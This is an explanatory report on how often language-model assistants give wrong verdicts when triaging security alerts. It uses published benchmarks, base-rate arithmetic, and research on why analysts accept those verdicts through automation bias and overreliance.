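# Security analysts' reliance on wrong language-model triage verdicts, and what it costs

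## How alerts are triaged and where the assistant's verdict enters

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks and responds to them. Detection tools raise an alert when something may be an attack, but most alerts turn out to be harmless. Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it as harmless or escalate it for investigation. Software companies now sell language-model assistants that read an alert with its evidence and give a verdict of malicious or benign, usually with reasons. Some verdicts are wrong, and an analyst who accepts a wrong one either closes a real attack or spends time on a harmless event. How often that happens depends on the assistant's accuracy, what analysts do with the verdict, and whether they see the alert at all.

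In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), the most common size for a fully staffed SOC was only two to ten people, and 79% of SOCs ran around the clock. Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) reports that 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

### One reported email

Suppose an employee receives a message about an unpaid invoice, distrusts the link in it and presses the report button. The report raises an alert, which joins a queue, and a junior analyst usually picks it up. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of work: tier-1 analysts do the first triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for threats.

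Microsoft's playbook for phishing (email that tricks people into giving up passwords or running malware) starts with the message. The analyst takes its identifier from the headers and runs a trace, which shows when it arrived, who else received it and whether the mail filter let it through. The analyst then uses sign-in logs and records from employees' machines to help determine whether anyone opened the attachment, followed the link or typed in a password. If a password may have leaked, the analyst looks for what an intruder would do next, such as odd sign-ins or a new permission for an outside application to use the account. Finally, the team removes the message from every mailbox, resets accounts and blocks the sender.

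Most of this happens only if someone decides early that the message is malicious. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review. Without that review, nobody checks who else received the invoice.

Tier-1 analysts often decide on little evidence. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) had five junior analysts at a commercial SOC think aloud through 400 investigations. The analysts were interns with about three months' experience, and the researchers had injected ten attacks into the data because real ones are rare. The analysts looked at the context of the affected machine in 97% of investigations, but at evidence about the attack itself in 58% and at related alerts in 48%. The median investigation took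 four actions, or eight when the alert belonged to an attack. In 24 cases, analysts cited a "404" response, which means the requested page did not exist, as a direct reason to dismiss the alert.

*HESP* (2026), a paper on triage agents, treats triage as a choice between explanations. A spike in failed log-ins and web errors looks like an attacker trying stolen passwords in bulk, but it could also come from an authorised scan, a misclassified health check or an administration panel left open to the public network. Looking up the source address may return "malicious", which fits several of these explanations. Reading the panel's configuration would immediately confirm or rule out the open panel, but an investigator will only do this if they still have that explanation in mind. A verdict that arrives before the investigation can therefore affect which explanations the analyst tests.

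Estimates of the time analysts spend range from 10 minutes for an alert to nearly an hour for an incident, which is a bundle of related alerts. Paubox's *Phishing costs less per message but more overall* (2026) gives a figure of 23.2 minutes per phishing email, down from 27.5 in 2022. It attributes this to Osterman Research's *The (Higher) Business Cost of Phishing* (2026), a survey of 128 professionals commissioned by the vendor IRONSCALES. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert, in a company where hundreds of alerts a day still need a person after filtering. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) reports averages of 53 and 58 minutes from opening an incident to resolving it, before any use of Microsoft's assistant and counting only incidents that analysts resolved within 12 hours.

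Security teams can receive far more alerts than their analysts have time to investigate. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored SANS Institute paper, calculates that a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to spend ten minutes on each. It also cites a survey finding that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the nine-person SOC of a research computing centre in Illinois, where about 13,800 network alerts a day remained after automatic blocking in 2020–2022. If all nine people had spent eight hours a day on nothing but these alerts, each alert would have received about 19 seconds of one person's time.

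### Counting right and wrong verdicts

According to Microsoft, more than 90% of the emails that employees report are harmless in most organisations. Our example has 1,000 reported emails, 100 of them real phishing, and an assistant that correctly labels 90% of the phishing emails and 95% of the harmless ones. These two rates are only illustrative. The six agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed between 3% and 70% of attack alerts.

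| | Verdict: malicious | Verdict: benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real phishing | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Harmless email | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of incoming alerts that are real attacks, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of real attacks that get a malicious verdict, here 90 in 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of malicious verdicts that are right, here 90 in 135, or 67%. Each false negative lowers recall and each false positive lowers precision, so a single "accuracy" figure doesn't show which kind of mistake the assistant makes.

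Microsoft's triage agent labels an email it judges benign a "False Positive", because it treats the employee's report as a false alarm. If the email was actually phishing, the agent's verdict is a false negative, despite the label.

When attacks are rare, even a detector that most people would call good can raise mostly false alerts. For example, a tool might check a million log-ins a day, ten of them by attackers. If it catches all ten and flags only one in a thousand harmless log-ins, it still raises about 1,000 false alerts a day, so 99% of its alerts are false. For at least half of its alerts to be real, it could flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless log-ins. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising this problem for security alerts as the base-rate fallacy.

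The detector's precision, about 1%, is the base rate of attacks among the alerts the assistant receives. At that rate, the assistant from the table would flag nine of the ten attacks and some 50 harmless log-ins, so its precision would drop from 67% to about 15% even though the assistant had not changed. It would be right on 95% of the alerts, while a tool that called every alert benign would be right on 99% and find no attacks.

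### Correct alerts about harmless things

This arithmetic counts every harmless alert as a mistake by the detector, but many are not. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs. The title comes from one practitioner, who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at them. When pressed, practitioners distinguished false alarms, where no security-related event took place, from benign triggers, where the rule matched exactly what its author intended but the organisation tolerates the activity. One analyst's example was a rule that works perfectly at detecting outdated, vulnerable versions of Java, which many companies use widely.

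Yang and colleagues found that at least 49% of 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022 were benign triggers, including 2.7 million from outside testers the centre had engaged to probe its defences. Another 27% came from failed attacks, overwhelmingly network scans. The researchers could not explain 24%. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, about one in 13,000.

The evidence that a suspicious event is a benign trigger is often missing from the alert and may not be in any log. The most persistent "attacker" in that data set, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented. An analyst in Alahmadi and colleagues' study recalled chasing a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a newly installed security tool nobody had mentioned. An analyst can ask colleagues about such things, but an assistant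 without access to these facts has little to go on except that the behaviour looks like an attack.

SOCs and researchers disagree about whether failed attacks count as "real", and the choice can change the base rate enormously. Yang and colleagues count only compromises that succeeded. The SOC in Kersten and colleagues' study likewise has its analysts dismiss failed attempts on internet-facing machines. Tsegai and colleagues count any alert that matches a step in a recorded attack, which makes 225 of their 1,247 test alerts attack-related, a base rate of 18%. Of those, 220 come from two kinds of scanning that preceded the more serious steps. Some SOCs would close many of these as routine, so missing an alert in that test would not always matter to a working analyst. But the scans were early steps in a campaign that later reached privilege escalation, where an intruder gains wider control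 of a machine, and a team that closed all of them would have had only five other attack-related alerts to work from.

The number of alerts also differs from the number of attacks. Yang and colleagues' 1,114 alerts came from three attacks: 1,101 from a single compromised database server, 12 from an attack through an open port, and one from an insider mining cryptocurrency. An assistant gets only one chance to catch the insider but many to catch the server compromise, although 1,069 of the server's alerts were of the same type and it might well make the same mistake on all of them. Four of the eleven successful attacks that the researchers matched against alerts from 2018 to 2022 could not be detected from network alerts, so no verdict on those alerts could have helped.

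### Advice, queue order and automatic closing

A triage system can use the assistant's verdict to advise the analyst, to order the queue, or to close the alert without human review. These uses differ in which mistakes a person can still catch. Microsoft's phishing triage agent, introduced in March 2025 and now generally available, does all three.

When the verdict is advisory, the analyst still opens every alert and sees the verdict beside the evidence. Microsoft shows it on a card in the incident page, with the main evidence and a link to the steps behind the classification. In the example of 1,000 emails, analysts see all 55 wrong verdicts (ten missed phishing emails and 45 false positives) and can catch each one if they look beyond the card. At 23 minutes each, 1,000 full checks take nearly 390 hours. Much of the time that advice could save comes from shortening these checks, which analysts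 also need in order to catch wrong verdicts.

The assistant's verdict can affect which incidents analysts look at first. Microsoft's agent tags the incidents it has handled, and analysts can filter for those with a malicious verdict. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, found that this prioritisation and the written explanations each contributed significantly to analysts' efficiency. Suppose the team has time for 500 of the 1,000 emails and starts with the 135 flagged ones, which include all 45 false positives. It can then read 365 of the 865 emails with a benign verdict. If it picks those at random, it will find about four of the ten phishing emails the assistant missed. The other six will stay in the queue and may never be read, since many teams never finish their queues.

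When the verdict is benign, Microsoft's agent resolves the alert automatically; when it is malicious, the agent leaves the incident open for an analyst. Analysts then read 135 emails instead of 1,000, which saves about 330 hours at the same 23 minutes per email (probably fewer in reality, since harmless emails may take less time). They can still correct all 45 false positives. The only errors they don't see in the ordinary course of work are the ten false negatives.

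However, the assistant should sometimes be compared with an automatic rule rather than a careful human reader. SOCs closed alerts automatically long before language models. Microsoft's console has a built-in rule that resolves reported-email alerts, and customers have to switch it off before the agent can triage them. For an organisation that relied on that rule, even an assistant with mediocre recall might show analysts phishing emails that nobody would otherwise have read.

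Closing an alert is also reversible in principle. The agent logs its reasoning, and an analyst can change a classification and, for email, save the reason as a lesson that the agent applies to similar messages. But somebody first needs a reason to open a closed alert, such as a second employee reporting the same invoice or a strange sign-in that leads back to it. Random checks catch few missed attacks. A supervisor who read 100 of the 865 closed emails would expect to find about one of the ten phishing messages. For the log-in alerts, where the base rate is 1%, there would be one missed attack among about 950 closed alerts, and a sample of 100 would fail to include it about nine times in ten.

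## How often assistants' verdicts are wrong, and in which direction

In tests from 2025 and 2026, language models missed between 0% and 100% of attacks and labelled between 0% and 90% of harmless alerts as malicious. Much of this variation comes from how the tests were set up, particularly whether the model had to find the evidence itself or received it with the alert.

### Agents that search for their own evidence

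Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH (October 2026) to resemble tier-1 work. It replays four days of recorded logs containing a staged attack. An agent receives one alert at a time, searches the logs in a live system using queries it chooses, then escalates or dismisses the alert. The base rate is 18%. The five agent designs in the main comparison all ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is well behind current ones.

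The simplest design runs up to three searches and then gives a verdict. It missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%), but its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged only one of the 1,022 harmless alerts. The four more elaborate designs all missed more attacks. The worst, chain-of-verification, generates questions to check its verdict and then revises it. It missed 70.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 69 harmless alerts.

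Many of the missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. When none of an agent's searches returned a record, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The simplest design dismissed 80%, compared with 27.6% when at least one search returned a record. A search can come back empty because the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine, but the agents often treated an empty result as a reason to close the alert. Most of these dismissals were correct because most alerts were harmless. Investigations that returned no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks.

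The model's verdicts became less accurate when it reviewed them in the same conversation. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, mostly by escalating harmless alerts. In chain-of-verification, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. The agents also didn't consistently search harder before closing an alert than before escalating it.

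The researchers then built a system called AIDA to address these failures. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, another challenges the verdict without seeing the reasoning, and a third makes the final decision, applying a stricter standard to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. With the same model and alerts, AIDA missed seven attacks (3.1%) and raised about 12 false positives. It cost 11 cents per alert, compared with less than 2 cents for the simplest design.

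GPT-4.1 was therefore capable of much better triage than the first five designs achieved with it. Much of the improvement may come from plain instructions to the first agent in AIDA rather than from the debate between agents. In a subset of 300 alerts, that agent working alone caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system, and the other two agents only cut false positives from five to one. The first agent's instructions include warnings that finding no related events does not make an alert harmless, and that dismissal is the riskier decision.

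The 3.1% also mostly reflects web scanning, which produced all but five of the attack alerts. AIDA missed four of those five, including one of the two for privilege escalation. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but they are the ones a SOC would least want to miss. On a second recorded attack with a base rate of 5.9%, AIDA missed one attack alert in 20. The agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long sweep, found only the original alert, and closed it.

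### Models that receive the evidence

A fixed workflow can do part of the search. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov tested this at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026). They took two half-hour stretches of logs from one web server, one from an attack and one from a quiet period, and invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". Four small models judged each stretch 100 times.

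With only the alert and a summary of the logs, no model labelled the attack malicious. Gemma 3 labelled it benign all 100 times and Qwen3 did so 35 times, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini almost always returned "uncertain". The paper's text describes all of these verdicts as benign, but its results table does not. In the workflow, the model picks from a set of ready-made queries and adds a keyword search. A further call to the model summarises the results, and another gives the verdict. With this workflow, Gemma 3 labelled the attack malicious in 81 runs and benign in four. Across the four models, benign verdicts on the attack fell from 136 in 400 runs to seven, and the models labelled the quiet period malicious in only two of 400 runs.

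This is a large change, but it concerns a single attack that suited the workflow well. The logs held 286 failed log-ins for one user, and the model had instructions to look for repeated log-in failures and search for words such as "failure". The error counts also leave out some of the work left to analysts, because "uncertain" verdicts don't count as errors. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes with the workflow, but it answered "uncertain" in all 100 quiet runs, so it would have handed every harmless alert back to an analyst.

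In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave the agent the file of network traffic behind each alert, cut to about 10,000 packets. Among 50 attacks and 50 harmless alerts, GPT-5 missed two attacks and raised no false positives, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed none and raised four. In another set of 35 alerts, each model missed one of the five attacks, which is compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 70%. The results on the larger set are far better than those of the simple agents in ALERT-BENCH. Newer models probably explain some of the difference, but these agents were also given the relevant traffic.

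Language models can miss attacks even when they are given the evidence. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with harmless activity that resembled the attacks. The experiments used two of Google's Gemini models and a small open model. The model received up to 25 of the events behind each alert, plus details of the people and machines involved. Language-model triage removed 90% of the false positives that reached it, but it also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks.

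### What an accuracy figure leaves out

In *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (2026), Rieger, Shah and colleagues at the University of Gloucestershire gave eight models 178 alerts from a small laboratory network. Of these alerts, 104 (58%) were attacks. The models received each alert on its own, without surrounding logs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner had similar accuracy, at 67% and 70%, but GPT-4o missed only six attacks and flagged 52 of the 74 harmless alerts, while DeepSeek-Reasoner missed 46 attacks and flagged eight harmless alerts.

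| Test and model | Alerts (base rate) | Attacks labelled benign | Harmless alerts labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues: GPT-4.1, simplest agent | 1,247 (18%) | 40.4% | 0.1% |
| Tsegai and colleagues: GPT-4.1, AIDA | 1,247 (18%) | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Eilertsen and colleagues: Gemma 3, no workflow | 200 runs (50%) | 100% | 0% |
| Eilertsen and colleagues: Gemma 3, workflow | 200 runs (50%) | 4% (15% uncertain) | 0% (48% uncertain) |
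| Jajodia and colleagues: GPT-5 | 100 (50%) | 4% | 0% |
| Jajodia and colleagues: Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 100 (50%) | 0% | 8% |
| Rieger and colleagues: GPT-4o | 178 (58%) | 5.8% | 70.3% |
| Rieger and colleagues: GPT-4.1 | 178 (58%) | 29.8% | 29.7% |
| Rieger and colleagues: DeepSeek-Reasoner | 178 (58%) | 44.2% | 10.8% |

Accuracy is a weighted average of two rates:

accuracy = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × share of harmless alerts labelled benign

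When only 1% of alerts are attacks, detecting them can contribute at most one percentage point to overall accuracy. If 100 of 10,000 alerts were attacks and the Gloucestershire error rates still held, GPT-4o would miss about six attacks and send analysts nearly 7,000 harmless alerts, for an accuracy of 30%. DeepSeek-Reasoner would miss about 44 attacks and send about 1,070 harmless alerts, for an accuracy of 89%. Calling every alert benign would be 99% accurate. Gemma 3 without the workflow called everything benign in the Oslo test, but it scored only 50% because half of the runs came from the attack.

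The direction of error also depends on more than the model. In Gloucestershire, GPT-4.1 made both kinds of error at about the same rate, but when the same version ran as the simplest ALERT-BENCH agent, it almost never flagged a harmless alert. The alerts, the instructions and the access to logs all differed, so the model a product uses is a poor guide to which mistake the product will tend to make.

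Some published figures don't show which kind of error is more common. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, tested a team of specialised agents on alerts from working SOCs. They report a "false-positive rate" of 14.2%, against 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but they describe computing this rate from "non-actionable" verdicts that turned out to be wrong. Taken literally, those are missed attacks rather than false alarms, and the results table gives no recall to check against. Microsoft reports both precision and recall for its phishing agent, about 80% each, so its false alarms and missed attacks can be assessed separately.

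### One model, the same mistake many times

Suppose an intrusion raises ten nearly identical alerts, and whoever reads them misses one attack alert in ten. If ten analysts read one alert each and their errors are independent, the chance that they close all ten is one in ten billion. If an assistant gives all ten alerts the same verdict, the chance that it closes all ten is one in ten. The analysts and the assistant close the same number of attack alerts on average, but the assistant is far more likely to miss the whole intrusion.

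There is good evidence that a model repeats its errors when it sees the same alert again. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, trained a model at the security company CrowdStrike on real alerts that analysts had labelled. At intervals they tested it eight times on each of 2,048 alerts. Early in training it was wrong all eight times on 39.5% of them. By the end of that training stage its accuracy was about 82%, but it was still wrong all eight times on 5.4%, and a majority vote over repeated answers cannot correct those errors. If its errors had been independent, a model with that accuracy would have been wrong all eight times on only about one in 800,000 alerts.

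The evidence is more mixed for similar alerts, which are a harder test. All five original ALERT-BENCH designs missed the same 26 attack alerts, 20 of which came from a single kind of scan. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts. But at least one design caught each of the other 199 attack alerts. Since all five ran on GPT-4.1, much of the repetition must come from how an agent investigates, and a second agent that searches differently could catch some of what the first one misses.

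It is less clear how far analysts' mistakes cancel out, because none of these tests had several analysts judge the same alerts. Differences in experience and habits should make analysts less likely to repeat each other's mistakes, but they can also share a bad rule, as the junior analysts in Kersten and colleagues' study did with "404" responses. Repeated errors do have one advantage, whether analysts or assistants make them, because a team that finds one can search its closed alerts for others like it.

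### From a test set to a particular organisation

One of the harmless alerts in the Gloucestershire test came from a "mouse mover", a script that keeps a computer's screen unlocked. It contained encoded commands, as malware often does, and the models had no way to check its purpose with anyone. A much simpler classifier, a linear support vector machine trained on labelled alerts from the same laboratory, missed about 11% of attacks and flagged 13.5% of harmless alerts. None of the eight language models achieved as good a balance. Training on local examples evidently helps, but alerts from one small laboratory resemble each other, which probably makes the classifier look more accurate than it would be elsewhere. The laboratory setting may have improved the language models' results too, because names such as "soclab.internal" could suggest a staged attack.

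*ADR* (2026) reports on a detection system for AI agents in use at a company. Analysts there reviewed the alerts it sent them and found that 17% were benign triggers, mostly caused by the company's own security testers.

Performance can also change within weeks at a single SOC. CrowdStrike's analysts were comfortable closing alerts automatically if 98% of the benign verdicts were right, so Khanna and colleagues set the required confidence level to reach that rate on two weeks of alerts. In the following week, only 90.8% were right, which means that wrong benign verdicts rose from one in 50 to about one in 11. The new alerts may have included unfamiliar kinds, or attacks may have become more common, which would lower the share of benign verdicts that are right even if the model performed as before.

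Models trained on old kinds of attack have particular trouble with new ones. Canale trained a small model first on labelled examples and then by rewarding correct verdicts. Before the reward training, the model closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had not seen. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% in six separate runs. Gemini 4, a much stronger model, closed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated companies, but it closed four attacks in three fresh simulations.

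Published tests are therefore better at showing how an assistant fails, for example by closing an alert after an empty search, than at predicting how often it will fail in a given organisation. To estimate that rate, the organisation needs to test the assistant on its own labelled alerts. To be 95% confident that the assistant misses fewer than 5% of attacks, a team would need to test it on about 60 attacks with no misses. These would need to be separate attacks, because the assistant might treat 60 alerts from one scan alike. Few SOCs see that many separate attacks, so most would have to stage them.

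## Why analysts accept a wrong verdict

Analysts can reject a wrong verdict, but people often accept wrong advice from AI. Much of the research on why they do comes from experiments outside security, in which doctors, tutors or members of the public used AI advice. The evidence from SOCs is thinner and includes a good deal of opinion.

### Errors of commission and omission

Human-factors researchers distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software, applies the distinction to AI. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. If the assistant calls a phishing email benign and the analyst closes the alert, the analyst has made an error of commission, even though the result is that nobody acts on the threat.

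An analyst can make an error of omission even when the verdict is correct. Suppose the assistant correctly classifies the email as malicious, but its summary omits that a colleague typed a password into the fake page. An analyst who works only from the summary will leave that account open to the attacker.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, defines commission more narrowly, limiting it to clinicians who follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. By that definition, an analyst who closed the invoice alert without opening the message would not have made an error of commission. The definition is awkward for security work because the contradicting evidence is often in logs the analyst hasn't looked at.

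Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for evidence, as when an analyst doesn't open the sign-in logs because the verdict was "benign". Complacency means monitoring a tool too little because it has seemed reliable. For example, a supervisor might stop reading samples of automatically closed alerts after a few quiet months. The two overlap, and most experiments can't separate them because researchers record participants' decisions but not which evidence participants looked at.

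### Measuring reliance

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had people answer a question, see an AI's answer, and then answer again. They used three measures, all restricted to cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's:

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements

overreliance rate = switches to a wrong AI answer ÷ disagreements where the AI was wrong

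underreliance rate = refusals to switch to a right AI answer ÷ disagreements where the AI was right

Suppose an analyst judges 100 emails, sees the assistant's verdicts and judges the emails again. The analyst's first judgment differs from the assistant's verdict on 20 emails. The assistant is wrong on eight of these, and the analyst switches to its verdict on two, so the overreliance rate is 25%. The assistant is right on the other 12, and the analyst switches on nine but not on the other three, so the underreliance rate is also 25%. The analyst switches on 11 of the 20 emails in total, so the switch rate is 55%.

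These rates leave out emails on which the analyst and the assistant independently made the same mistake. If there are four such emails, the assistant is wrong on 12 in total, and the analyst ends up wrong on six of those (the four shared mistakes and the two switches). Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, would call this an overreliance rate of 50%, because they count every case in which the AI and the person were both wrong. But the analyst would have been wrong on four of the 12 without the assistant. Only the other two mistakes, or 17 percentage points, are overreliance in the sense that matters to a SOC, because only those would disappear if the team switched the assistant off.

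A large share of the wrong verdicts that analysts accept can be mistakes they would have made unaided. In Bono's trial, analysts accepted 54% of planted wrong malicious verdicts, but unaided analysts made the same mistake on 48% of those emails. Analysts accepted 46% of planted wrong benign verdicts, while unaided analysts made the same mistake on 17% of those emails.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues also included a condition without AI. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by crediting effort rather than just saying "good job". Each participant judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. In the four with AI help, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, supplied the labels, and 16 of the 20 were right. The table gives the share of judgements that participants got wrong. For the condition without AI, it covers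 the same kinds of case, but participants couldn't see the label.

| What participants saw | Tutors, AI wrong | Lay people, AI wrong | Tutors, AI right | Lay people, AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| AI label | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Label and highlighted text | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Label and written reasons | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Label, highlighting and reasons | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

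Where the AI was wrong, more than half of the unaided judgements were wrong too, so GPT-4 had evidently erred on cases that people also find hard. Seeing the label alone raised the error rate by 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for lay people. Lay people agreed with 76% of the wrong labels, but they would probably have made about seven in ten of those mistakes anyway.

For every 20 judgements lay people made, the label prevented about 1.4 errors and caused about 0.9, which raised their accuracy from 71% to 74%. The AI alone was 80% accurate.

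*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces overreliance. Srinivasan and Thomason always had participants decide first, but SOC analysts often see the verdict together with the alert. Srinivasan and Thomason's figures may therefore understate how often analysts would follow a wrong verdict.

*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) compared two focus groups of master's students with a background in security, but it could not measure overreliance, even with an unaided group. Eleven students worked through six security tasks unaided, and ten could use any language model they liked. The group with models generally did better. For example, 88% of them correctly identified one email as legitimate, compared with 18% of the unaided students. Their answers were also more uniform. All of them chose deception technology,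 such as decoy systems, as the defence against persistent, well-resourced attackers, compared with 55% of the unaided students. Uniformity helps when the shared answer is right, but on one of the hardest questions several students with a model chose the wrong defence.

Pekaric and colleagues conclude that language models can increase automation bias, especially in less resilient people. But they planted no errors and didn't report what the models advised, so readers can't tell which wrong answers came from a model. In their evidence on resilience, questionnaire scores correlated with task performance at 0.86 in the group with a model and 0.49 in the unaided group. The groups had only ten and eleven students, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. The resilience scores in the group with a model also barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30.

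### What practitioners blame

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in a SOC and had used language models. They included seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or heads of security, and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. The interviews averaged 79 minutes. Participants listed possible uses for language models, drew their ideal workflow and argued against it. They then rated five risks chosen by the researchers: invented or inaccurate output, bias, declining performance over time, leaks of sensitive data, and overreliance.

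In almost all the interviews, participants gave overreliance the highest rating of the five listed risks, mainly because they expected it to cause missed attacks. Most wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. The ranking covers only those five risks, and people who volunteer for a study of language models may think about them more than their colleagues do.

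Participants mostly attributed overreliance to human factors rather than the technology. Thurner and colleagues identified seven such factors, which the table compares with the other evidence in this section.

| Factor | Practitioners' explanation | Evidence beyond the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust suggestions more | Experiments, mostly outside security |
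| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently | Survey opinion |
| Normalisation | Growing trust drifts into uncritical acceptance | Experiments that link trust to reliance |
| Time pressure | Busy analysts accept output as a shortcut | Indirect: an experiment with forced pauses |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired analysts evaluate output less critically | None |
| Presentation bias | Wrong explanations can still be coherent | Experiments with mixed results |
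| Identification | Analysts feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI | None |

A SOC manager described how several of these factors might combine. People start to trust a language model because it works in their daily lives. It works in security operations too, so at some point they skip a review because that is easier, and then they skip the next one. The model ends up making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

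This is plausible, but Thurner and colleagues classified it as something the manager envisaged rather than observed. A few participants admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. The real number may be higher, because people tend to overstate how careful they are at work.

### The cost of checking

An analyst can accept a benign verdict with one click, but checking it properly may take an hour. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Accepting a verdict unchecked can be sensible if the assistant is accurate enough.

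*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which most participants had little ability to check the AI. The participants, 125 high-school graduates, judged a language model's answers to difficult university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Among participants who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution judged correctly 80% of the time. Those who said they couldn't solve the problem were right 47% of the time, about the same as chance. The problems people recognised may also have been easier, so their ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

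Analysts who know their organization's systems can check some verdicts with almost no effort. The SOC manager who worried about skipped reviews also recalled a language model that kept flagging nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. Anyone who knew the backup schedule could reject that verdict at once. A new analyst, or one at an outside provider with many customers, might have to find somebody to ask, and would be more tempted to accept the verdict.

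### Time pressure, fatigue and shared responsibility

Only the interviews provide direct evidence for these three causes. Srinivasan and Thomason provide some indirect evidence for time pressure. They made lay people wait ten seconds before giving a final answer whenever the participants reported high trust in the AI. The pause reduced overreliance on science questions, which suggests that some people had accepted wrong answers in haste. But the task was very different from working through a queue of several hundred alerts, and the benefit of slowing people down doesn't show how much a heavier workload would harm their judgment. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a language model.

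Fatigue seems an even more obvious problem in SOCs that run around the clock, but none of these experiments compared tired participants with rested ones. The volunteers usually answered only a short series of questions.

Analysts may check less when they feel the decision isn't entirely theirs. One head of security asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the head of security or the vendor would answer for a language model's mistake. If a team blames analysts for overruling a correct verdict but excuses them for following a wrong one, analysts have a reason to follow the model's verdict whatever they think of the evidence. Clear personal responsibility might make them check more. Both predictions are reasonable, but the interviews cannot show how strong either effect is.

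### Inexperience

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment that found the largest differences between experience levels. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced.

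The higher figures come from mammograms with correct suggestions, not from unaided reading. Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, so the falls of 37 to 60 points probably overstate the harm the wrong ones did. The experiment still gives good reason to think that experience protects people somewhat, but that even very experienced people remain vulnerable.

In the tutoring experiment, the tutors also followed wrong labels less often than lay people. Superior knowledge probably doesn't explain this, because the tutors were no better at the task unaided (70% accuracy against 71%). They were also much younger on average (22 against 39) and might have differed from the lay people in other ways. The tutors rejected more of the correct labels too. With the label alone, they made mistakes on 21% of the responses that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 13% for lay people.

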